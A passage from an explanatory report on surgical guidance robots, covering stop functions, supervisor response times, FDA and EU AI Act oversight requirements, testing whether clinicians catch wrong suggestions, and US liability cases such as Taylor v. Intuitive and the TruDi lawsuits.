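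These are shares of reported problems, so they don't show how often a team should expect to have to stop using the robot during an operation. A hospital can measure that by recording every case. In *Robotic-Assisted Spinal Instrumentation from C1 to S1*, a British neurosurgical centre reported abandoning the robot or changing to the conventional technique in 2 of 39 operations (5.1%). With so few operations, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 16.9%. Other hospitals often don't record such failures. *Clinical outcomes and complications of robotic-assisted spine surgery* notes that no study of the ExcelsiusGPS spine robot had tracked how often the robot lost navigation during surgery.

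### What the stop button does

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop. Each can cause harm when an instrument is inside the body.

| Category | What the machine does | Possible danger inside the body |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | The arm may sag or drift if it has no brakes |
| 1 | Brings the arm to a controlled stop, then cuts power | The instrument travels a little further, and the arm may sag afterwards |
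| 2 | Brings the arm to a controlled stop and keeps power on | A rigid arm holds the instrument while the tissue moves |

According to *Physical AI*, the machinery standard generally requires an emergency stop to use category 0 or 1, with exceptions where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard. The main stop button on ARTS is category 2, which keeps the power on so that the arms hold their position without sagging. They move again only after a separate reset. Another emergency button on each arm's control unit cuts the power. Staff need to know before the operation starts which button holds the arms in place and which cuts the power.

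They also need to know whether the robot has stopped. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) examined RAVEN II, a research robot whose brakes engaged when the operator released a foot pedal or when a regular signal from the software was lost. But the safety controller received no feedback from the brakes, so it couldn't confirm that they had worked.

A stop command can also fail. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists a missed voice command, an unregistered touch on the screen and slow fault detection among the reasons a robot could keep moving when it should stop. It rates missed and late stops as high risks and unnecessary stops as a low risk. Its main remedy is to provide at least one way to stop the robot that doesn't depend on the screen.

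The current edition of IEC 80601-2-77, the safety standard for surgical robots (IEC, 2023), sets binding requirements for mechanical hazards, fault conditions, control accuracy and usability. It is based on the premise that the surgeon keeps some level of control or supervision. One annex compares stopping functions, and another gives equations for stopping performance and minimum distances. Both annexes are guidance, so a manufacturer can comply with the standard without following them. A draft revision (IEC, 2026) is open for comment.

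A surgeon who knows only that a robot meets the standard therefore doesn't know enough about what happens when someone presses stop. The standard may not even cover some guide-holding robots, as Chinzei noted of the original draft. Hospitals should ask the maker whether the arm holds its position or goes limp, how far it moves before it does so, whether the cutting energy also shuts off, and how staff remove the instrument during a power cut. They should then check the answers on a model.

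Some tasks also have moments when no kind of stop is safe. A clip half closed around an artery may be more dangerous than one fully open or fully closed. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for supervising robots, would have the robot slow down, continue the current action to a safe intermediate point and then hand over control. If nobody takes over in time, the robot makes a controlled stop. This works only if the robot's information is still reliable. If the displayed position is in doubt, completing the action could do more harm than stopping.

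### How quickly a person can take over

The time available to a supervisor depends on the distance d to the nearest structure that the instrument must not touch and on its speed v:

t = d / v.

The kidney robot cuts at no more than 2 mm per second, which gives its supervisor about 3 seconds to respond over a 6 mm margin. The robot's other speed limits would leave much less time over the same distance.

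| Movement | Highest speed | Time to travel 6 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting or moving inside tissue | 2 mm per second | 3 seconds |
| Moving near tissue without touching it | 5 mm per second | 1.2 seconds |
| Moving in free space | 60 mm per second | 0.1 seconds |

Once the supervisor stops the program, the robot's controller begins the stop within 0.008 seconds. A tool moving at 2 mm per second travels less than 0.02 mm in that time. Nearly all of the delay comes from the supervisor, who has to notice the problem, decide that it is real and reach the control.

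The design allows 3 seconds for a response, but there seems to be no good measurement of how fast surgeons respond when using needle or electrode robots. The delays in the hip reports are the minutes a team lost, not the seconds before someone stopped the robot. A hospital could measure response time by freezing the display or shifting the target without warning while a clinician guides a needle through artificial tissue. Until someone does, it would be unwise to rely on a supervisor to interrupt a fast movement near a vessel.

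Approval steps avoid much of this race because the robot stays still unless a person acts. *Unleashing the Potential* describes the first use in patients of a robot that carries out programmed steps to repair the aorta, the body's largest artery. The robot could have run the steps without a break, but the team made it wait after each one until the surgeon clicked a button. The surgeon could also override the robot and later return it to automatic mode. But someone still has to catch any fault that occurs during a step, while the robot is moving.

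## What regulators require before such a system is sold

A surgeon who approves a robot's suggestion has rarely seen the evidence supporting the robot's use and relies on a regulator to check it. In the United States, that regulator is the FDA, which usually asks the maker to compare the new robot with an older one.

### How a guidance robot reaches the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Agler (2026), an official in the agency's surgical devices office, outlines the routes to market in the slides *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*. The maker of a moderate-risk (class II) device normally files a *510(k)*, arguing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. If there is no predicate, the maker can use the *De Novo* route, which creates a new type of device and sets controls that later versions must meet.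 Caption Guidance, the heart-ultrasound program, took this route in 2020. The maker of a high-risk (class III) device has to show safety and effectiveness directly. Agler warns that adding autonomy can move a class II device onto this stricter route.

The FDA can clear a robot that does more of a procedure than an earlier device to which it is compared. The XACT robot sits on the patient's body and drives a needle towards a target that the physician has chosen on a CT scan. The physician presses a foot pedal to advance the needle, and the robot steers it. The iSYS 1, one of its two predicates (the earlier devices used for comparison), only aims the needle, and the physician pushes it in by hand. The XACT robot therefore does much of what the physician does with the iSYS 1. The maker argued that the technological differences were minor and raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness,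 and the FDA (2019) found the robot substantially equivalent to its predicates.

The maker's summary of its evidence includes bench tests of accuracy, registration, rigidity, needle strength and electrical safety. In 40 procedures on anaesthetised pigs, the robot reached every target, with an average error of 1.41 mm. In patients, it reached the target in 27 of 31 cases, and physicians completed the other four by hand. The summary gives no average error for patients, which matters because the Epione robot's first insertions were much less accurate in patients than in pigs.

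With 31 patients, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. None of the patients had a serious adverse event, but a robot that seriously injured 9% of patients would have about a 5% chance of injuring none of 31. The summary also lists no test of whether physicians notice when the robot is heading for the wrong place.

### What clearance leaves open

Clearance means the FDA found the robot comparable to its predicate for a stated use. It doesn't show that patients do better with the robot than with a skilled physician working by hand, because the legal comparison is with another device.

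Regulators can also accept short-term evidence. In *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, the FDA says it cleared surgeon-controlled robots for several operations common in cancer patients on the basis of 30 days of follow-up. That is long enough to find many surgical complications but not to learn whether the cancer returns.

A hospital also can't treat FDA clearance as evidence that its surgeons know when to refuse a robot's suggestion. The FDA checks that makers of surgical robots have adequate training programmes, but leaves it to makers, physicians and hospitals to supervise and accredit physicians' training.

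### The draft guidance on surgical robots

In September 2026 the FDA published a 50-page draft guidance on what it wants makers of robotically assisted surgical devices to submit. Its subjects include motion and position control, system stability, latency, visualization, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*).

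Latency is the delay between a command and the robot's response. A maker has to consider it together with speed, because during a 0.1-second delay the experimental kidney robot would travel 0.2 mm while cutting but 6 mm at its top speed in free space.

The draft will probably affect few of the systems discussed here. According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a blog post by an insurer, the draft covers robots that a practitioner operates from a console in the same room. It excludes autonomous robots, robots operated from outside the room and interventional catheters, although the FDA thinks some of the advice may be relevant to autonomous and remote systems. A guide-holding robot such as Cirq probably falls outside the draft because it has no console from which the surgeon operates the instrument. The robot that delivered clips to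 a heart valve would probably be excluded as an interventional catheter.

RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want narrower cybersecurity requirements, closer agreement with the FDA's other guidance, and answers to questions about animal testing and simulation. In a letter of 23 November listed by Targeted News Service, AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, asked for more risk-based and less prescriptive guidance. A more risk-based approach could help if it shifted effort from routine components to dangerous decisions, but it could also give makers more freedom to decide that a test with clinicians is unnecessary.

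The FDA has included surgical robots among its guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Draft guidance only describes what the agency is considering, and even final guidance generally consists of recommendations.

### The workshop on autonomous and remote robots

The FDA took up the robots that the draft leaves out at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. Its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), invited makers, clinicians and patients to describe their experience and discuss how to weigh benefits and risks. The planned topics included terminology, technical questions and future policy. The FDA is still asking basic questions about autonomous robots, although RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses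 on safety and promise* reports that it has authorized more than 50 robotic systems.

Those questions are becoming urgent. Medmarc notes that in August ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, announced up to $175.3 million for projects that include autonomous robots to treat strokes from inside blood vessels. The workshop did not create any requirements. Readers looking for later documents may find that FDA pages now say "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" because of an executive order.

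### From information to autonomous action

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on AI that can produce open-ended output such as text. The paper proposes judging each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

The first scale has four grades: non-directive information, action-directing information, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that helps makers obtain clearance, gives a heart-risk score as the FDA paper's example of the first grade and advice to go to an emergency department as its example of the second. Risk can vary widely within a grade. Automatically prescribing antibiotics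 for a confirmed throat infection ranks as less risky than automatically starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

Most guidance robots don't use generative AI, so the grid applies to them only by analogy, though it is still useful for comparing them. The placements below are one reasonable reading and do not come from the FDA.

| System | Grade of activity | Possible harm from a wrong output | What could change the placement |
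|---|---|---|---|
| Probe guidance, such as HeartFocus | Action-directing: an arrow shows where to move the probe | Usually limited, because the user can try again | A beginner may accept a misleading image that an expert would reject |
| Guide-holding robot, such as Cirq | Supervised action while aiming; action-directing during insertion by hand | Severe in the brain | A new scan before insertion could expose a wrong aim |
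| Robot that inserts after approval, such as XACT | Supervised action | Moderate to severe, depending on the organ | Less independent if it needs a fresh approval for each short movement; more so if it starts by itself |

The Shanghai needle robot starts inserting by itself once the predicted error is below 0.5 mm, so the decision to begin is close to fully autonomous, even though people chose the path. If a surgeon had to approve the start, the same hardware would be acting under supervision.

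Agler's slides include two products for ordinary surgery, one that advises the surgeon and one that acts by itself. When an instrument leaves the camera's view, Covidien's software marks on the screen where it went. Moon Surgical's Maestro moves the camera by itself to keep the instrument in view. Both use machine learning to track instruments, and both have 510(k) file numbers, so the route to market does not distinguish the product that advises from the one that acts.

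The grid has a weakness when it is used to judge robots that only aim the needle. A 3 mm registration error sends the needle to the wrong place whether a motor or a surgeon pushes it, yet a robot that inserts the needle gets a higher grade than one that holds a guide for the surgeon. A regulator that asked for less evidence for the guide-holding robot would be assuming that the surgeon's hand protects the patient, which is true only if the surgeon can feel or see the error.

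Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper singles out measurement functions, because users may be unable to tell whether a measurement is correct. Registration is such a function, because a surgeon can't see whether the displayed target is 3 mm from the real one. Regulators therefore have good reason to demand stronger evidence for registration, whether a clinician or a robot moves the needle.

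FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. It combines the severity of a harm with its probability. The grid measures severity but not how often the output is wrong, so a program that errs once in 20 suggestions and one that errs once in 20,000 can fall in the same square. The grid can help regulators decide how much testing a device needs, but not whether the device is safe.

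The FDA's discussion paper also has no legal force. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA paper doesn't link its grid to the three device classes or specify the evidence for each part of the grid. The comment period closed on 19 October, and Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

The paper also raises the question of whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a sale if makers monitor their devices more closely afterwards. Innolitics supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of the software, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This argument is sensible for software that changes often and whose mistakes can be reversed, but weaker for a needle in the brain, because the first patients would be harmed before anyone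 learned of a fault. Makers would also have to record how often surgeons use a system and which suggestions they refuse, because the TruDi reports showed that complaints alone are not enough for monitoring.

### When advice becomes direction

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. According to Agler, exempt software must not process medical images or signals from the body. It must also display or analyse medical information, give recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for them. If it fails any of these four conditions, the FDA can regulate it.

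Planning a path on a CT scan or guiding an ultrasound probe involves processing medical images, so programs that do either fail the first condition. They remain regulated even if the maker calls the output a suggestion or adds an "accept" button.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that, under the FDA's January 2026 guidance on this exemption, it matters whether software supports a professional's judgement or replaces or directs it, and whether the professional can check the software's reasoning. The August paper uses similar ideas, but the two frameworks don't match exactly.

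If the screen shows only an instruction to turn a knob one and a half times, the surgeon must either obey or refuse. If it also shows the scan, the detected tube, the predicted path and the distance to the target, the surgeon can review much of the basis for the instruction, but the output still tells the surgeon specifically what to do. Hall Render reports that the FDA regards directiveness as a matter of degree, and that a program can direct action without words such as "should" or "recommend". By the same logic, a line on a scan that shows exactly where to cut can be as directive as a written command.

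Reviewing a suggestion also takes time and knowledge. A surgeon with three seconds before a needle reaches a vessel has no real opportunity to disagree with the suggested path, even if the screen shows the same information that a planner would have an hour to study.

### The European duty of human oversight

In the European Union, a guidance robot must meet the Medical Device Regulation, and its AI may also have to meet the AI Act of 2024. The regulation generally requires all but the lowest-risk devices to have a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has designated to assess them. The AI Act classifies an AI system as "high-risk" if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body.

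Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

The maker must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the user to carry out, or do both. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

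An approval step fits the wording well, but an "accept" button alone would not meet the requirement. A surgeon who can refuse a path but can't see the blood vessels along it can override the robot but lacks the information to interpret its output. The duty to allow a safe stop also requires more than cutting the power.

The AI Act applies in addition to the device rules. The maker can combine the paperwork, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of its assessment of the device. The device rules already require makers to reduce the risk of errors in use, whether or not the device contains AI. This matters for robots that follow fixed geometrical calculations, which may not count as AI systems under the Act but can have registration errors as large as those of robots that use machine learning.

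The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 August 2028. A robot already on the market by then generally has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so hospitals could use older systems for years without the protection of Article 14.

How the EU AI Act will apply to medical devices is also uncertain. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements apply only through each sector's own rules. Supporters want to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. But the explicit duty to address automation bias could disappear unless the device rules adopt it.

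### Must makers show that clinicians catch errors?

None of these rules clearly requires a maker to measure how often clinicians reject wrong suggestions. The exemption for decision-support software depends on a professional being able to review the basis for a recommendation, and Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the system. A maker could provide a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button without finding out whether surgeons still accept most of the wrong paths.

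The requirements could be read more strictly. Article 14 calls for *effective* oversight, and a notified body could reasonably ask how the maker knows that it is effective. Agler says automation bias is well documented across healthcare AI and that human factors testing could reduce the risks of autonomy. According to Innolitics, the discussion paper proposes tests of communication that cover automation bias and tests of AI agents that cover human checkpoints before irreversible actions. These proposals come closest to addressing the problem, but they are for generative AI and are not requirements for guidance robots.

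In human factors testing, people who resemble the intended users carry out important tasks under realistic conditions while observers look for mistakes. The FDA has long recommended these tests when errors in use could cause serious harm, typically with at least 15 people from each user group. MedTech Dive reported that the agency also planned, if resources allowed, to finalize guidance on what human factors information manufacturers should submit.

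These tests often check whether users can operate the device, including whether they select the right patient, fit the needle correctly and find the stop button. They show whether users catch bad advice only if the maker deliberately includes some in the test, which depends on whether the maker has listed "the clinician accepts a wrong path" among the hazards to be tested.

Such a test would not have to be large. Suppose that n clinicians each receive one wrong suggestion, hidden among correct ones, and all of them refuse it. The highest miss rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

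1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 15 clinicians this is 18%, and with 59 it is 5%. A test with 15 people therefore can't prove that misses are rare, but it can expose a serious problem. If clinicians caught only 39% of wrong suggestions, as the surgeons did with the faulty overlays, the chance of all 15 catching theirs would be less than one in a million. The maker would also have to report how many correct suggestions the clinicians refused, because otherwise people who refused everything would pass.

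If a maker's safety case relies on the surgeon to stop a bad movement, the surgeon's approval is one of the device's safety measures. ISO 14971 already expects makers to verify that their safety measures work, so the maker should test whether surgeons catch planted errors instead of assuming they will because they can intervene. Makers could fairly object that the result depends on which clinicians they recruit and how obvious the errors are, and that the FDA regulates devices and generally not the practice of medicine. Neither point justifies leaving the test out.

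Until regulators ask for this evidence, hospitals can request it before they buy. The most useful figures are how many wrong suggestions clinicians saw in testing, how many of these they refused, and how many correct suggestions they refused. If the maker doesn't have these figures, the hospital should not count the approval step as a proven safeguard, and should rely more on independent scans, limits on each movement and a tested way to stop the robot.

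## Who is legally liable for a wrong position

Suppose a hospital buys a needle robot without asking for those figures, and a radiologist uses it to biopsy a patient's liver. The robot proposes a path, the radiologist approves it, and the robot drives the needle in. The tip ends up 8 mm left of the target and cuts an artery. The patient needs an emergency operation and misses months of work.

Khanna and colleagues ask whether the maker, the hospital or the surgeon will be responsible when a robot makes such an error. The patient can sue all three, but she has to prove something different against each.

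| Defendant | Claim | What the patient has to prove | How it could arise here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Negligence | Care below the standard of a competent colleague | She approved the path without checking the registration |
| Hospital | Negligence by its staff, or its own | A careless employee, or poor training, supervision or maintenance | A technician typed in the wrong needle length |
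| Maker | Manufacturing defect | This robot differed from its own design | A joint in the arm was loose |
| Maker | Design defect | The whole model is unreasonably dangerous; some US states also require proof that a safer design was feasible | The software accepts a marker that has slipped |
| Maker | Inadequate warning | The maker failed to disclose a danger, and a proper warning would have changed what happened | The manual doesn't mention how far the needle can bend |

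A software fault usually belongs under design, because every copy of the program contains it.

The patient must also prove that the failing caused her injury. In civil cases, she generally has to show that each point is more likely true than not.

### Why an 8 mm error proves little by itself

The Epione robot's first insertions in patients missed by 11.1 mm on average, so an expert witness could truthfully testify that a first miss of 8 mm is not unusual. But the radiologists using Epione then corrected nearly every needle, so the patient's lawyer would ask whether the radiologist in this case scanned partway through the insertion and what she did about the error.

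An injury can also have more than one cause. Suppose an artery is 4 mm wide and its near edge lies 6 mm to the left of the target. Engineers later find that a registration fault moved the path 5 mm to the left and that the needle bent another 3 mm in the same direction. Neither error alone would have reached the artery, but together they put the needle 8 mm off target and inside it. If the fault was a design defect and a competent radiologist would have noticed the bend on a scan, both the maker and the radiologist helped cause the injury.

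If the registration fault was 7 mm and the bend only 1 mm, the needle would have hit the artery even if it had stayed straight. The radiologist's failure to correct the bend then made no difference, unless the same scan would also have shown the registration fault.

When several defendants are at fault, some US states make each pay only its own share. Others let the patient collect the full sum from one defendant, who can then try to recover part of it from the rest. The difference matters to the patient if one defendant has little insurance or has gone out of business.

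### When following or refusing a suggestion is negligent

An approval step doesn't transfer the clinician's duty of care to the robot. Courts ask what a reasonably competent specialist would have done in the same situation, and usually rely on other specialists to tell them. For the liver biopsy, those experts would discuss whether the radiologist checked the registration, looked for vessels along the path and stopped when something seemed wrong.

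The time a clinician has to catch an error also matters. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues point out in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation* that surgical AI guides irreversible actions in real time, leaving no time to cross-check a wrong recommendation. This would help a radiologist defend herself if the robot veered off in the last second, but much less if she had ten minutes to examine the path before approving it.

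In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out how US courts would probably treat a physician who follows or rejects AI advice. The advice can be right or wrong, and it can match usual practice or depart from it, which gives eight combinations. In four, the patient receives the right treatment, so there is no injury to sue over. The other four are listed below, with examples adapted to needle placement.

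| The suggestion | The clinician | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual and wrong | Follows it | The path is a standard one, but this patient has an artery in an unexpected place | Probably not liable |
| Usual and right | Refuses it | The clinician replaces a standard path with her own and hits an artery | Probably liable |
| Unusual and wrong | Follows it | The robot proposes a path that specialists would normally avoid, and it hits an artery | Probably liable |
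| Unusual and right | Refuses it | The clinician takes the standard path, but the unusual one would have missed the artery | Probably not liable |

In all four cases, the result depends on whether the clinician kept to usual practice, not on whether the robot's suggestion was correct. A clinician who fears a lawsuit is therefore safest using the robot to confirm what she would have done anyway, but she then loses the suggestions that could improve on usual practice. As robots become common, following their suggestions may become usual practice, and refusing them will then carry more legal risk.

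These predictions come from general negligence law, not from decided cases about AI. They also apply better to a choice between treatments than to an error in position. A registration fault can make a standard path end in the wrong place, so the radiologist follows a suggestion that looked usual but was wrong. Whether she is liable will probably depend on the checks that competent colleagues make before they approve a path. If most of them touch several landmarks or take a new scan and she did neither, the path's normal appearance on the screen won't help her much.

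### What mock jurors decided

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a physician was negligent, and jurors may not reason as legal scholars predict. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues had 1,334 US adults read about a fictional lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some participants read that an AI had also missed it, and others read that the AI had found it.

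| Missed condition | Sided with the patient when the AI also missed it | Sided with the patient when the AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

Participants were 15 to 23 percentage points more likely to find the radiologist liable when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI. Radiologists who agreed with a mistaken AI were not clearly better protected than those who had used no AI. Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong, at least in the brain-bleed case. A lawyer defending a clinician who rejected a correct suggestion would therefore want the jury to hear how often the system is wrong.

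An earlier experiment tested something closer to the choice a clinician makes at an approval step. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had about 2,000 US adults judge a physician whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting advice to give the standard dose, but rejecting advice to give an unusual dose offered no similar protection.

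The second result conflicts with the legal prediction that a physician is much safer refusing unusual advice. Jurors may see a physician who follows a computer's advice as careful, even when it departs from usual practice.

Both experiments used short written cases, and participants didn't deliberate with each other or hear experts argue. Neither experiment involved a needle or a robot. Still, they suggest that a clinician faces the greatest legal risk from a jury after rejecting a suggestion that turns out to be right. This gives clinicians another reason, besides automation bias, to accept suggestions.

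### What the hospital answers for

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees. If a technician enters the wrong needle length, the patient can sue the hospital without showing that its managers did anything wrong. In the United States, many surgeons and radiologists are not hospital employees, so patients often also argue that the hospital itself was careless.

The best-known case about a surgical robot, *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, arose from a 2008 operation in which a urologist at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot. The urologist had performed at least 80 such operations by open surgery but only two with the robot, both supervised by an experienced user. Harrison then allowed him to operate alone. Two other hospitals in the state required three or four supervised operations, and experts testified that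 surgeons don't become confident with the robot until they have done 150 to 250 operations with it.

Taylor was the first patient the urologist operated on without supervision. Intuitive, the robot's maker, had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three such operations. Because of his weight, the urologist didn't tilt him steeply head-down, although Intuitive had warned that any other position was unsafe. During the operation Taylor's rectum was torn. He needed a ventilator, could no longer walk unaided and died about four years later. One doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

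The hospital and the doctors settled before trial, so no jury decided whether two supervised operations were enough preparation for the urologist to operate alone. But Washington law makes a hospital responsible for the competence of its medical staff, and Intuitive's lawyer accepted that the hospital, Harrison, had to judge whether the urologist could do so safely.

In the case of the 8 mm needle, the patient's lawyer would ask how many supervised insertions the radiologist had done, when someone last tested the robot's accuracy and whether the hospital had acted on any recall. After the TruDi recall, for example, a hospital that let surgeons keep using the faulty curette with the old software would have had little excuse.

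### When warning the doctor is enough

Under the *learned intermediary doctrine*, which most US states apply in some form, a maker can meet its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the doctor, who knows both the product and the patient and decides what to tell her. If the liver robot's manual clearly explained that needles can bend by several millimetres in the liver and that users should scan partway through insertion, its maker would have a strong defence against a claim that it failed to warn.

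In Taylor's case, the jury found that Intuitive had warned the urologist adequately. His widow argued that the company should also have warned the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided who could use it. The Washington Supreme Court agreed, set aside the verdict and ordered a new trial. Justice Owens (2017), in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, wrote for the majority that a doctor is an intermediary between the maker and the patient but not between the maker and the hospital. Hospitals need the warnings to set their own requirements for surgeons.

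The court also held that strict liability, not negligence, governs claims about inadequate warnings for such a device, so a manufacturer can be liable for them even if it was careful.

Justice Madsen agreed on both points but dissented from the result. She argued that Intuitive's duty to warn the hospital was a duty to the hospital alone, so the patient's widow could not recover damages for its breach. She also pointed out that the widow had already settled her claim over the hospital's decision to let the urologist operate. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, called the decision an unwarranted expansion of the law. The decision binds only Washington courts and interprets that state's statute, so courts elsewhere can decide otherwise.

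Madsen has a point that the maker's duty to warn the hospital is several steps removed from the patient's injury. But a hospital sets its training requirements to protect patients, and it can't set them sensibly if only the surgeon knows the risks. The majority's rule therefore seems better for a guidance robot, especially if the maker's warnings include how often clinicians fail to notice wrong suggestions.

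The maker can also blame the surgeon. The urologist had ignored very specific warnings, and the court held that the jury could consider whether his negligence was a *superseding cause*, meaning a later act that breaks the link between the maker's failing and the injury. The maker of the liver robot might likewise argue that the radiologist's approval broke the link, but this argument is weaker. The Washington courts allow the defence when the maker did not foresee that a user would ignore its warning. The liver robot's maker designed it to offer suggestions for approval, and automation bias is so well documented that the maker should foresee clinicians approving some wrong ones.

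### How a patient can show that the robot was defective

Patients often know only what their surgeon tells them. In a Mississippi case, *Nalder v. Walsh*, a surgeon used a robot to place screws in a patient's spine, and one went into the wrong place. According to the patient, the surgeon told him the robot had "reprogrammed" itself onto the wrong vertebra. The surgeon moved the screw during the same operation, but the patient says he was left with nerve problems in his right foot. The patient sued both the surgeon and the robot's maker.

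In July 2026 a federal judge let the claims of defective design and manufacture continue. Hudson (2026), who writes for a blog on the defence of drug and device makers, reports that they rested on two allegations: the surgeon's account, and an FDA letter sent to the maker six months before the surgery that identified five unreported events suggesting the robot had malfunctioned. The judge dismissed the warning claim because the patient had not said what warnings the maker gave, what they should have contained, or whether a better warning would have stopped the surgeon from using the robot.

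Hudson thinks the judge was too generous, since the patient had not explained how the robot departed from its design or what a safer design would be. The patient has passed only the first stage and will need evidence of a defect later. The surgeon's account is weak evidence by itself, because he is also a defendant and benefits if the jury blames the robot.

### How FDA clearance affects claims in state courts

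Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, which federal law can override through *preemption*. Whether preemption protects the maker of a medical device depends mainly on how the device reached the market.

The US Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance generally leaves state-law claims intact, because it sets few specific safety requirements. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that premarket approval, the stricter route for high-risk devices, does impose such requirements. A patient therefore can't sue the maker of a device approved this way for failing to do something different from or beyond those requirements, but can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty. The law is less settled for De Novo devices, for which the FDA writes special controls.

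The XACT needle robot came to market through 510(k) clearance, which would probably not stop a claim that its design was defective. The maker might still want to present the clearance to the jury as evidence of safety, and courts differ on whether to allow this.

Two rulings from 2026 show how preemption can affect a case. Law360's *Arizona Federal Judge Finds Certain Claims For Defective Screws Are Preempted* (2026) reports that a woman lost her negligence claims over spinal screws but could continue her defective design claims. Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Case Alleging Defective Heart Device Caused Death, Allows Amendment* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Texas dismissed a family's claims against the makers of a heart device but gave the family 28 days to rewrite them.

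Under these rules, if the FDA moves a robot that acts more independently to premarket approval, the maker has to provide more evidence before selling it, but an injured patient has fewer ways to sue the maker. The patient may then have to rely on a claim against the clinician, even though the clinician controlled less of the movement.

### The two lawsuits over TruDi

Both patients who allegedly had strokes after sinus surgery with TruDi sued in Texas. The same surgeon operated on both.

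Erin Ralph had surgery in Fort Worth in June 2022. Before suing, she asked a Texas court to make Acclarent testify and hand over documents. She wanted to know whether the surgeon, the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation or the navigation system was to blame. Her lawyer said the surgeon's records showed that he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". A representative of the monitoring company had testified that everything seemed to be working properly.

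The trial court granted her request, but an appeals court reversed the order on 7 June 2024, two weeks before her deadline to sue Acclarent. According to Justice Walker's opinion in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024), she had not shown why the benefit of questioning the company before a lawsuit outweighed the burden. She already had some evidence of a defect, including the recall and complaints from surgeons, and Acclarent had offered a sworn statement identifying who supplied the AI.

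Ralph also feared that a federal court would find her claim preempted and dismiss it at once. The risk of preemption is usually small for a navigation system cleared through a 510(k), but a patient who can't see the maker's documents may struggle to describe the defect in enough detail to avoid dismissal.

She later sued Acclarent and others in Dallas County, alleging that TruDi had "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Donna Fernihough, who had her operation in May 2023, sued Acclarent and several manufacturers in federal court in Fort Worth. According to Reuters, she alleges that the surgeon had warned Acclarent about unresolved problems with the AI, and that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. Reuters could not confirm either allegation.

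Acclarent denies the claims in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or make it. This could be a strong defence, because Texas law generally protects a seller that didn't make the product. The exceptions include a seller that took part in the design, so it matters who decided to add the AI and who tested it.

The surgeon's evidence may also be disputed. Acclarent paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. Integra, which now owns Acclarent, says he is no longer a consultant for the system.

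Both suits were continuing in February 2026, and neither had established that TruDi caused a stroke. That month, Law360's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reported that a federal judge in Fort Worth had told the parties in a suit over AI-guided surgery, apparently Fernihough's, to settle a dispute about evidence themselves. Court orders keep some material in both cases confidential, so other hospitals that use TruDi can't learn from it yet.

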